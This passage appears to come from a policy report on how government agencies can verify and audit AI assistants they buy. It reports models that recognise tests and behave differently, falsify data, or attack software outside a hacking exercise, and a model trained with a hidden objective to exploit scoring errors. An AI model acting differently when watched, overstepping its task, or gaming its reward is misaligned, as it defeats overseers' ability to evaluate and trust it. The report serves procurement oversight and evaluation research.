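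Arena now requires developers who want a leaderboard score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Enforcement depends on someone noticing the difference, which was easier with Maverick because thousands of people could compare it with its rivals. It would be harder with an assistant built for one agency, which would have far fewer expert users.

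A vendor can also openly deliver a different system from the one the agency tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that flagged certain prompts, and in Anthropic's own apps the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts. Developers who used the API got a refusal unless they had set up another model to answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers had to decide which of these systems to measure and, in one coding tool, had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

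The benefits assistant could have the same problem. If a claimant wrote that they had stopped eating so they could pay the rent, a safety filter might pass the message to a different model that had no information about emergency payments. A test of the main model alone would miss this. The agency should therefore ask its questions through the website that claimants will use, from ordinary accounts that the vendor can't identify, with all filters switched on.

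Unannounced tests, which GSA's clause also allows, make it harder for the vendor to swap in a better model for the test. But a single test can still miss a problem that comes and goes. If the vendor switched to a cheaper model at busy times, adding up to a tenth of the week, one test at a random moment would have a 90% chance of missing it. Ten tests at separate random moments would still have a 35% chance of all missing it. Spreading the 1,000 questions over a month would be better.

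### Models that recognise tests

None of these measures helps much if the model itself can distinguish test questions from real ones, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Some models may be more honest or careful when they recognise a test, whether or not anyone trained them to be, though a model may also recognise a test and answer as it would have anyway.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest in each family did best. A 2025 study, which Li and colleagues summarise, used different transcripts and found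 scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, so they probably overstate how often it does so unprompted. They also depend on the transcripts used. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated conversations with some Claude models as more realistic than others. Their real conversations came from public sources, which may not be typical of any one company's use.

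Another method is to count how often a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before it answers. The rates in the table come from different settings, so only rates from the same setting are comparable. Apollo Research is an outside evaluator that tests models for deception.

| Model | Setting | How often its reasoning mentioned a test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's tests for scheming, 2025 | Up to a third of runs | Li and colleagues |
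| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tests at successive stages of training, 2025 | Rose from 20% to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, 2026 | 27.7% | OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same tests, same reasoning effort | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replays of real coding tasks | 2.8% | OpenAI |
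| GPT-6 Astra | Replays of the same tasks | 9.6% | OpenAI |

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical method could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal states of each of the six models examined. The models therefore contain this information, but the finding doesn't show that they use it.

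Evaluators already discount some of their results because models can recognise tests. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests that tempted it to commit blackmail and other crimes, because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it does not trust the tests to represent what the model would do in a real emergency. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about the model, partly because Astra recognised tests so often and partly because it had only three days for testing. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a leading model.

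It is less clear how much evaluation awareness changes what models do. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier models but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found that Astra committed 53% fewer serious violations than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. When it excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the figure was 57%. Astra's advantage therefore does not seem to come from the tests it openly recognised, but this check can't rule out an effect from tests it recognised without saying so.

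Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises on a simulated network. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise, but it often considered that the network might be fake. The institute could not tell whether Astra would have done the same on a real network. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside projects in only 2 of 500 runs.

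For the benefits assistant, the risk probably depends on the type of question. A model that doesn't know a deadline can't produce it just because it recognises a test, although it might look up the rules more carefully. Evaluation awareness matters more for tone and honesty, such as whether the assistant discourages people from appealing. If the assistant recognised half of 1,000 questions and was always fair on those, a perfect score would provide only as much evidence as 500 questions it didn't recognise, and the upper limit on its rate of unfair answers would double from 0.3% to 0.6%. The agency would not know what share the assistant had recognised, so it could not correct the limit with any confidence.

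### Checking real use

The best way to keep a model from recognising a test is to use real work as the test. OpenAI tried this by replaying past tasks. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had a new model, Astra, complete that step with simulated tools. When another model had to pick the real version from a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of cases for the models that had done the original work. Part of that gap may come from differences between the models rather than between real and replayed tasks.

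The agency can avoid simulation entirely by marking a random sample of the answers that claimants have received. The assistant cannot behave differently for the test, because at the time there is no test. This also covers most of the ways a vendor could game the system, since it would have to improve the service for everyone to do well on a random sample of it. Sampling has other drawbacks:

- Claimants may already have acted on a wrong answer. During a trial period, a caseworker could check each answer before the claimant sees it.
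- Real questions don't come with model answers. A caseworker may have to look up the claimant's file to judge whether the advice was right, which takes longer and requires access to personal data.
- People who get a useless answer may give up and never explain what they needed, so the conversation can look successful.
- Rare problems may not appear in the sample at all, and the agency still needs test questions for those.

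Researchers with access to a model's internals can also weaken the signal inside it that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed models' safety-related behaviour. A purchasing agency will rarely have that access, particularly in the US, where OMB advises agencies not to demand model weights. The agency could instead ask the developer for the results of such a test.

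### Secret questions and public criteria

Industry reasonably objected to the secret benchmarks in GSA's draft clause, since a vendor should know the standard it has to meet. But buyers have an equally good reason to keep test questions secret, because a vendor that knows them can prepare for those questions and neglect behaviour the test doesn't cover.

The truck engines illustrate both problems. Because the EPA published its exact test conditions, manufacturers could design engines for those conditions. When the agency later acted against emissions outside them, the manufacturers could argue that it was enforcing an unwritten rule. The EPA might have avoided much of this dispute with a limit that expressly covered normal driving and a test that sampled driving conditions at random.

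A benefits agency can do the equivalent by publishing the criterion and keeping the questions secret. Schools do this when they publish a syllabus and past papers but not next year's exam. Before bidding, vendors should be able to see:

- the number of questions and the maximum number of errors
- what counts as an error, including whether a refusal to answer does
- how the agency will choose the questions, for example at random from last year's enquiries, with a fixed share for each benefit
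- who will mark the answers, and how a vendor can challenge a mark
- 50 or so sample questions with marked answers.

A vendor with this information can test its assistant on its own questions and estimate its chances before it bids. The vendor can try as many versions as it likes, because choosing the best one on its own questions does not bias the agency's test.

After the test, the agency should show the vendor the answers it marked wrong. This reveals little if the vendor hosts the model, since its servers have already received all the questions. Sharing the answers also makes the result easier to defend. If the vendor shows that caseworkers used an outdated rule, the agency can correct the score. If the vendor can't show such an error, it has less ground to claim that the test was arbitrary. The agency then needs new questions for the next test, so a fair procedure requires it to keep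 paying for question writing.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a bad test. The questions might leave out disabled claimants, or the answer key might contain errors that no bidder has an interest in reporting. An independent reviewer could check the questions in confidence beforehand, ideally with help from someone who advises claimants. But keeping the questions secret doesn't fix a poor criterion. If the published rules don't count "please telephone your local office" as a failure, a vendor can pass without seeing the questions.

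## Whether claims about training and management can be checked

The benefits agency can mark the assistant's answers itself, but it can't watch the developer choose training data or attend the vendor's risk reviews. For these, it depends on records and statements, mostly from the vendor. Certifiers of medical devices and US agencies that buy weapons and software have relied on similar evidence for years, and it has sometimes failed them badly.

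### Satisfying a process criterion on paper

The easiest way to game a management criterion is to write the documents and ignore them. At the benefits assistant's vendor, one employee could fill in a quarter's entries in the risk register on the afternoon before an audit. If the auditor only confirmed that the entries exist, the vendor would pass. The auditor might discover the problem by picking one reported error and asking to see what the staff had changed because of it.

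A vendor can also narrow what the auditor looks at. Its certificate may cover the office that runs the servers but not the team elsewhere that fine-tuned the model and wrote the system prompt. Makers of security products narrowed their evaluations in much the same way under the Common Criteria.

In most certification schemes, the company chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose the client by being strict. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Some plants kept hiring their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and their plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once,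 so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

A vague statement can pass an audit even when the auditor is honest. If a vendor attests that it "follows industry best practice in selecting raters", it is hard to imagine a fact that would prove it wrong. An auditor could, however, look for evidence against a claim that benefits caseworkers rated at least 30,000 of the answers used in training. At two minutes each, those ratings would have taken 1,000 hours, so there should be invoices or payroll records for about that much work.

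### Implants with a valid certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with a CE mark. EU law allowed makers of such devices to use a procedure called full quality assurance, in which a notified body audited the company's quality system, examined the design on paper, and then visited periodically to check whether the company was following the system. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 TÜV also certified the design, which specified a silicone gel made by Nusil. By then PIP had been using a different, unapproved gel for well over a year.

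According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), which relied on facts from the German courts, TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance, and never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French courts, however, found that its auditors did check the purchasing department from November 2004 onwards. If so, they missed an obvious discrepancy. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 of the implants that year, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). It deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but didn't invent any purchases of the approved gel. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming.

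French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud and counted TÜV among the victims. TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. It also argued in court that matching gel to implants meant sorting through many materials and product lines, which made sense only if the auditors already suspected something. It added that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, a rate typical of the industry. If that figure is right, outcome data would also have failed to reveal the substitution for years.

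Courts disagreed about how much TÜV should have done:

- In 2015 a French appeals court cleared it and overturned a 2013 award, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported.
- In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it must stay alert, and if evidence suggests that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to find out. National law decides whether patients can claim compensation from it.
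- In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected liability based on TÜV's contract with PIP, in the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020). It accepted liability on other grounds, according to MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020).
- In 2021 another French appeal ruling awarded €3,000 to each plaintiff, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).
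- In 2023 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, agreed that TÜV had breached its duties, because the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. It still quashed the compensation. The appeal judges had blamed TÜV for CE marks dating from April 2001, before the fraud began, so the case went to a court in Lyon.

Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further French decisions from 2024 that support holding the certifier liable. Even so, an agency that buys a certified product should not count on recovering its losses from the certifier, at least not quickly.

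*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) changed the EU's rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of devices from the factory or the market. For the riskiest devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities of these bought match the number of devices made, which would have exposed PIP in 2004.

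The surprise visits may not last, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed allowing them only "for-cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). In an open letter, which TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* summarised in July 2026, notified bodies objected that inspectors would often find defects only after a suspicion arose or someone was hurt. They also complained that the reform threatens their finances, so they have a stake in the outcome. But PIP supports their argument, because a for-cause visit requires someone to notice a cause, and TÜV's auditors failed to do so for years.

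### Security scores that contractors gave themselves

The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to follow a security standard with 110 requirements. For years it mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that the armed services and defence agencies had no processes to verify that contractors were using the required controls, according to Inside Defense.

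The inspector general picked 26 contractors, but only nine had contracts that the audit could evaluate. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) reports that the audit came after contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents in a little over three years. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) lists deficiencies among the nine, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and unfixed known vulnerabilities. These were basic failures, but nine companies are too few to estimate how common such problems were across the industry.

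From November 2020, contracting officers had to verify that contractors had implemented the standard. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) points out that this requirement covered only new contracts and those the department extended. Contractors also mostly scored themselves, on a scale from −203 to 110, and submitted the result.

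The US Department of Justice has pursued contractors over such claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. These are some of the settlements it has announced:

| Contractor | Date | Payment | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements |
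| Penn State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Lacked required controls and misstated when it would have them |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a score of 104, and did not correct it promptly after a consultant arrived at −142 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Used an internal system without the required controls on defence contracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Submitted a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist |

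Companies usually settle such cases without a finding of liability, so some of the allegations remain unproven. All five cases began with whistleblowers, several of whom had worked on security for the contractor. Insiders could compare the score with the network itself, but the contracting officer saw only the score.

The department's longer-term answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors with less sensitive information still assess themselves every year. Many of those subject to the 110 requirements will need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years, and a government team also assesses contractors doing the most sensitive work. CMMC terms began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and the department scheduled wider use of outside certificates to begin a year later.

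Contractors choose and pay their outside assessors under CMMC, so the conflict of interest remains. CMMC also requires a senior official to affirm every year that the company still complies, so a contractor that lets its security lapse after the assessment must either admit it or sign a false statement. The certificate shows that a contractor has the required controls, but the programme is too new for anyone to know whether certified contractors lose less data.

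### The secure-software form

The US government also tried attestation for ordinary commercial software. In 2020, hackers reached several federal agencies through a compromised update from the software company SolarWinds. A presidential order followed in May 2021, and in September 2022 OMB issued memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain a signed statement from software makers that they followed secure development practices. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

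The practices on the form came from a NIST framework for secure development. Some were fairly definite, such as separating the systems used to build software from other systems. Another, making a "good-faith effort" to keep the supply chain for source code trustworthy, was so loose that almost any vendor could have met it.

The Trump administration first withdrew a plan to write the form into federal procurement regulations, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts. On 23 January 2026 it ended the requirement altogether. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, gave these reasons:

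- The process was "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security.
- It diverted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own software.
- It ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

Agencies may still use the form if they wish, and they may require vendors to supply a list of a program's components on request.

Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that members of an industry group promoting secure development did not find the form especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would produce most of the evidence anyway. The group's main concern was that the form covered only part of the NIST framework. Its members are presumably better prepared than small vendors, for whom the complaint about burden could still be true.

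Neither Vought nor Lipner offers evidence on whether the form made software safer. Agencies had used it for less than two years, and Vought does not report that vendors had signed false statements. Calling the form "unproven" is therefore fair, but the word applies equally to the tailored requirements that replaced it and to the documents that Vought had told agencies to collect from AI vendors only six weeks earlier.

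### Checking how a developer trained a model

An inspector can count a factory's deliveries, stock and finished goods. Training leaves mostly digital records, which are easier to alter, and inspecting the finished model doesn't show how it was trained. A buyer can still check much of what a supplier claims, and the table lists the methods from least to most intrusive.

| Check | What it can prove | Cost | State in 2026 | What it can't show |
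|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the developer says it did | A few days of reading | Routine | Whether the account is true or complete |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff describe the same work as the documents, and what they intended | Days of skilled questioning, plus protection for those who speak | Familiar in other fields, uncommon in buying AI | What staff don't know or won't disclose |
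| Training logs | When training ran, with what settings and files | Days or weeks of an engineer's time | Developers keep logs for their own use, and auditors have no common format | Whether the developer edited the logs or left runs out |
| Data and intermediate models | What the model learned from, and when a behaviour appeared | Weeks of expert work in a secure place | Done in research and litigation, rare in procurement | Effects that nobody can see in the data, and data withheld from the auditor |
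| Cryptographic or hardware proof | That a stated computation produced this exact model | Heavy computing or special chips | Prototypes on small models | Whether the training was any good |

Interviews are probably underrated. An auditor can ask five raters separately what they did when both answers were wrong, and compare their replies with the written instructions. Interviews can also provide evidence of intent, which logs don't record directly. Intent matters for the US ban on deliberately encoded ideology.

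Whistleblowers may know about training runs missing from the documents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it would do little for a worker who knows that no caseworker rated the assistant's answers. The False Claims Act is more useful, because it protects the worker from retaliation and gives a successful whistleblower a share of the money recovered.

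Auditors can check a developer's logs against records that someone else keeps. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company's bills show how many hours it used and when. If a contractor supplied the raters, the contractor has timesheets. These checks are similar to comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it made. A developer that claims three weeks of safety training but paid for two days of computing would need to explain the discrepancy. A developer that owns its chips and employs its own raters leaves fewer outside records to check.

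Reading the training data is slower and doesn't always help. It would have revealed nothing in the number-sequence experiment. Intermediate models, usually called checkpoints, are copies the developer saves during training. An auditor can ask each one the same questions and see at which stage the assistant began to discourage appeals, without guessing which examples were responsible.

### One scheme for proving a training run

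Cryptography offers a way to check the whole story instead of parts of it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a version in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which builds on an earlier idea called proof of learning. In simplified form it works like this:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. It can't choose them freely, which stops it from searching for a convenient set.
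2. It computes a hash of the data, the code and each checkpoint. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original. The developer deposits the hashes with the auditor, so it can't rewrite the record later without being caught.
3. When training ends, the auditor checks that the hash of the last checkpoint matches the delivered model.
4. The auditor picks some intervals between checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the training on the listed data and compares the result with the later one. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept a close match.
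5. The auditor also tests what each checkpoint remembers. A model briefly predicts text better just after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the developer listed for that interval, the developer may really have used something else.

Repeating the work takes a lot of computing. Suppose a run has 1,000 equal intervals and the auditor repeats 50 chosen at random, which uses about 5% of the original computing. If the developer faked ten intervals, the auditor has a 40% chance of hitting at least one. If it faked only one, the chance is 5%. The memory test takes less computing and can cover every interval, but it may miss a handful of extra examples, which is a weakness given the charter experiment.

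Researchers broke the original proof of learning by constructing false records that passed, mainly by exploiting the differences that the auditor has to tolerate. Choi and colleagues' tests caught all the attacks known at the time, but they were run on small language models and aren't guaranteed to catch new attacks. The scheme also can't detect training that the developer did after the last checkpoint unless the auditor checks the hash of the model that claimants will use. The auditor has to see the data and the weights.

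A zero-knowledge proof would remove that last requirement, because it lets the auditor verify that a computation was correct without seeing the data or weights. But these proofs are slow to generate. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on an image model with 10 million parameters. Language models have billions of parameters, and their training takes many thousands of steps.

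Checking with hardware is faster but requires trust in the chip maker. Some of Nvidia's chips can sign a report that identifies the software they are running, and cloud companies already sell this feature to customers who want to protect their data. A similar report could link a training program to the model it produced. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines extracted the secret keys used to sign such reports. A developer that owns its machines has the same access, so it might be able to forge the reports.

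Checking is easier in the benefits agency's case. If a small firm fine-tuned an open-weight model on a few hundred caseworker letters, an auditor could repeat the entire run in an afternoon and compare the results. The auditor would not need to sample parts of the run, and the check would cost far less than marking 1,000 answers. The method is therefore most practical for the training that the vendor itself controls, but it does not verify what the original developer did before releasing the model.

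### What auditors find with more access

Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine and modify its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need the weights to search efficiently for inputs that cause failures, to study how the model reaches its answers, and to test whether a little further training brings back behaviour the developer had suppressed. The paper also argues for access to documents, code and data, because these help auditors decide where to look.

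An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to this argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the kind of scoring model used for RLHF. One of the supposed errors was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who did not know the model's objective then investigated it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, while the team that could only ask the model questions did not.

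A test with four teams and one artificial model provides limited evidence. The three successful teams had access to both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. Some of their methods relied on searching the training data, which requires no expertise in a model's internal workings. This is encouraging for purchasing agencies, because arranging a search of the data is easier than finding a laboratory that can interpret weights. In the US, OMB advises agencies against demanding weights but is less restrictive about requests for data.

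More access is unlikely to help an auditor measure plain errors. To find out how often the assistant misstates a deadline, for example, the auditor should ask it about deadlines. Access matters more for behaviour that appears rarely or that the model may conceal during a test.

### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons for secrecy. Their data, raters' instructions and training settings are very valuable to competitors, and anyone who copied the weights would have the product. The data may also contain personal information. Some developers have a less sympathetic reason, since records of the data could help copyright holders sue them.

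One option is for the auditor to inspect the data at the developer's office. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let authors who were suing it inspect training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. Casper and colleagues suggest similar physical safeguards for audits, along with confidentiality agreements and software that lets auditors run their tools on a model without downloading it. The auditor could then report only conclusions to the agency, such as whether caseworkers rated the answers and whether any later training rewarded something else.

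Inspection under the developer's control also has problems. In November 2024, the New York Times's lawyers complained that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their search results from a machine set up for inspection in the newspaper's lawsuit. OpenAI denied fault. The developer also chooses what goes into the inspection room. PIP's auditors saw a factory that employees had tidied for them, and a developer could just as easily leave out a folder. Hashes deposited during training would make this harder, because the auditor could ask for every item on the list of hashes.

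Smaller buyers don't have the resources to negotiate all this for each contract. Several agencies could share one audit of a widely used model, which would also reduce the number of people who see the developer's secrets. If a developer still refuses an audit, an agency should treat its claims about training as unverified and give them no credit when it compares bids.

### False statements and poor scores

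Statements about training and management have one legal advantage over test results. If the benefits assistant gets 30 answers wrong instead of 20, the vendor has failed to perform, and the agency can use the remedies in the contract. If the vendor signed a statement that caseworkers had rated the training answers, knowing that none had, the False Claims Act may apply. The government can then recover up to three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and any employee who knows the truth has a financial reason to come forward. Outside the US, the agency would depend on national law on fraud and misrepresentation.

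The US government must prove that the vendor knew the statement was false, or deliberately or recklessly avoided finding out, and that the falsehood was material to the government's decision to pay. A contract term that makes the disclosure duties material, as OMB recommends for AI, helps to prove materiality. Precise wording helps to prove knowledge, because it is hard to prove that a company lied about having made "reasonable efforts", whereas the number of caseworkers it employed is a fact. The June draft of GSA's clause would have let contractors rely on attestations from their suppliers, and those attestations would have been much more useful if they stated facts of this kind.

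This advantage comes more from the vendor's signature than from what the signed statement covers. A vendor that signs a false report of its own test results faces the same liability, so an agency can get the same protection for outcome evidence by making the vendor sign for its scores. Liability can also take years to arrive, as it did for MORSECORP, which submitted its score in January 2021 and settled in March 2025. A claimant who lost a month's rent because of a wrong deadline would get nothing from such a settlement, since the money goes to the government and the whistleblower.

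## Which criteria resist gaming, and how contracts can combine them

Vendors can game any criterion, but some kinds are much harder to game than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied contracts in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. Around the same time, the economist George Baker studied performance measures that only partly match what the employer wants. A simplified version of their models can help analyse how hard each kind of criterion is to game in the case of the benefits assistant.

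### How much of a better score is real

Suppose the vendor raises its test score by *q* points through real improvement and by *g* points through gaming, and the agency sees only the total, *q* + *g*. Real improvement costs the vendor *c*<sub>q</sub>*q*²/2 and gaming costs *c*<sub>g</sub>*g*²/2, so each extra point of either kind costs more than the one before. The next real point costs about *c*<sub>q</sub>*q* and the next gamed point about *c*<sub>g</sub>*g*.

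A vendor that wants to reach a pass mark as cheaply as possible will keep choosing whichever point is cheaper, until the two cost the same:

*c*<sub>q</sub>*q* = *c*<sub>g</sub>*g*

The real share of the gain is therefore:

*q*/(*q* + *g*) = *c*<sub>g</sub>/(*c*<sub>q</sub> + *c*<sub>g</sub>)

The table sets *c*<sub>q</sub> at 4 and the pass mark ten points above the assistant's current score. The vendor's cost is in arbitrary units.

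| *c*<sub>g</sub> | Real points | Gamed points | Real share | Vendor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 100 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 160 |

An agency that replaces public test questions with secret ones is trying to move from the first row of the table to the last. The vendor then has to spend four times as much to pass, so it will probably charge more or not bid. For European cars, where about 65% of the apparent fuel savings were false, the formula implies that gaming cost carmakers a little over half as much as real improvement.

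With a bonus, unlike a pass mark, making gaming harder doesn't produce more real improvement. If the agency pays *b* for each point, the vendor improves the assistant until the next real point costs *b*, however hard gaming is. Making gaming harder only saves the agency from paying for false points. Doubling the bonus doubles both real improvement and gaming.

For a training or management criterion, an auditor's finding replaces the score. Let *q* be the vendor's real work, such as risk reviews, and *g* the paperwork that only makes it look done. Let *k* measure how much each unit of real work improves the assistant's behavior. The share of apparent compliance that benefits claimants is *k* × *c*<sub>g</sub>/(*c*<sub>q</sub> + *c*<sub>g</sub>). If the practice is hard to fake (*c*<sub>g</sub> = 16) but *k* is only 0.25, the share is 20%, no better than for an easily gamed test.

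A process criterion can therefore fail because the vendor fakes the practice, as PIP did with its implants, or because the practice is real but has little effect on the product, as with the security evaluation of Windows 2000. An outcome criterion has a weakness similar to the second if the test questions differ from what claimants ask. But the agency can improve the questions itself, while estimating *k* for a training method requires research that mostly doesn't exist yet.

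### Behaviour that no test covers

The formula assumes that every kind of real improvement raises the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied cases where this is false, such as a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Opponents of the plan feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the exam.

Their model supports this fear. If a worker has limited attention, rewarding one task draws effort away from the others, so the employer should weaken the reward when the other tasks are hard to measure. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even when the employer can measure one task well. Similarly, a large bonus for correct deadlines could lead the vendor to neglect how the assistant treats someone in distress.

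Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two alternatives to rewards. One is to restrict what workers may do, as employers often do when performance is hard to measure. The agency could forbid the assistant to advise anyone against applying and require it to pass such cases to a caseworker. The other is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. If a conventional program calculates the deadlines, the agency can hold that program's supplier to a strict error limit and pay a fixed fee for the conversational part, which it supervises more closely.

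The choice of vendor matters too. *Misaligned agents* (2026) models managers whose performance is measured imperfectly. It finds that stronger incentives on the badly measured part of the job make gaming worse, but that choosing the right manager reduces it. A vendor that reported its own errors on an earlier contract may therefore be worth a slightly higher price.

The formula also assumes that gaming is deliberate. If a language model behaves better because it detects a test, the score rises at no cost to the vendor, and penalising the vendor would not directly prevent this.

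### When cheating pays

Some kinds of gaming cost the vendor almost nothing unless someone discovers them. Audits and penalties can make these expensive too. In *Self Regulation, Corrective Policy and Goodhart’s Law* (2016), an early draft of their study of cars, Reynaert and Sallee add a penalty that depends on the amount of gaming. A vendor profits from cheating unless the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain.

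*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to estimate the chance that an audit detects a deficiency. If an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time, the chance of catching one particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over three annual audits, it rises to 1 − 0.68³, or 69%.

Suppose the benefits contract is a single order worth $4 million, and the vendor can save $500,000 by skipping work it promised. The 25% cap in GSA's clause would limit the vendor's liability for removal costs to $1 million. The other amounts in the table are illustrative.

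| What the vendor loses if caught | Total | Expected loss at 32% detection | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped removal costs only | $1 million | $320,000 | 50% |
| Removal costs, plus $1 million profit on lost contracts | $2 million | $640,000 | 25% |
| All of these, plus fraud damages of three times a $1 million loss | $5 million | $1.6 million | 10% |

With only the capped penalty, cheating is profitable. Lost contracts make it unprofitable if other agencies find out what the vendor did. Fraud damages have the largest effect, but they require a knowingly false statement. A vendor that merely tuned its assistant to the test therefore faces at most the losses in the second row.

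The agency can also deter more cheating by checking before it pays. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models a cheat who, if detected, loses the expected gain and also pays the penalty. Under the $1 million cap, this lowers the detection rate needed from 50% to 33%, since the $500,000 gain is a third of the $1.5 million combined loss.

Very large penalties can deter honest vendors from bidding. Even a careful vendor can expect to fail the 1,000-question test about one time in 20, so a $5 million penalty for failure would cost it $250,000 on average, and it might not bid. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) calls the general problem an "over-penalization trap". The agency should reserve the heaviest penalties for false statements and respond to a failed test with a repair period and a retest. A vendor's assets also limit what it can pay, so a small firm may be unable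 to pay $5 million whatever the contract says.

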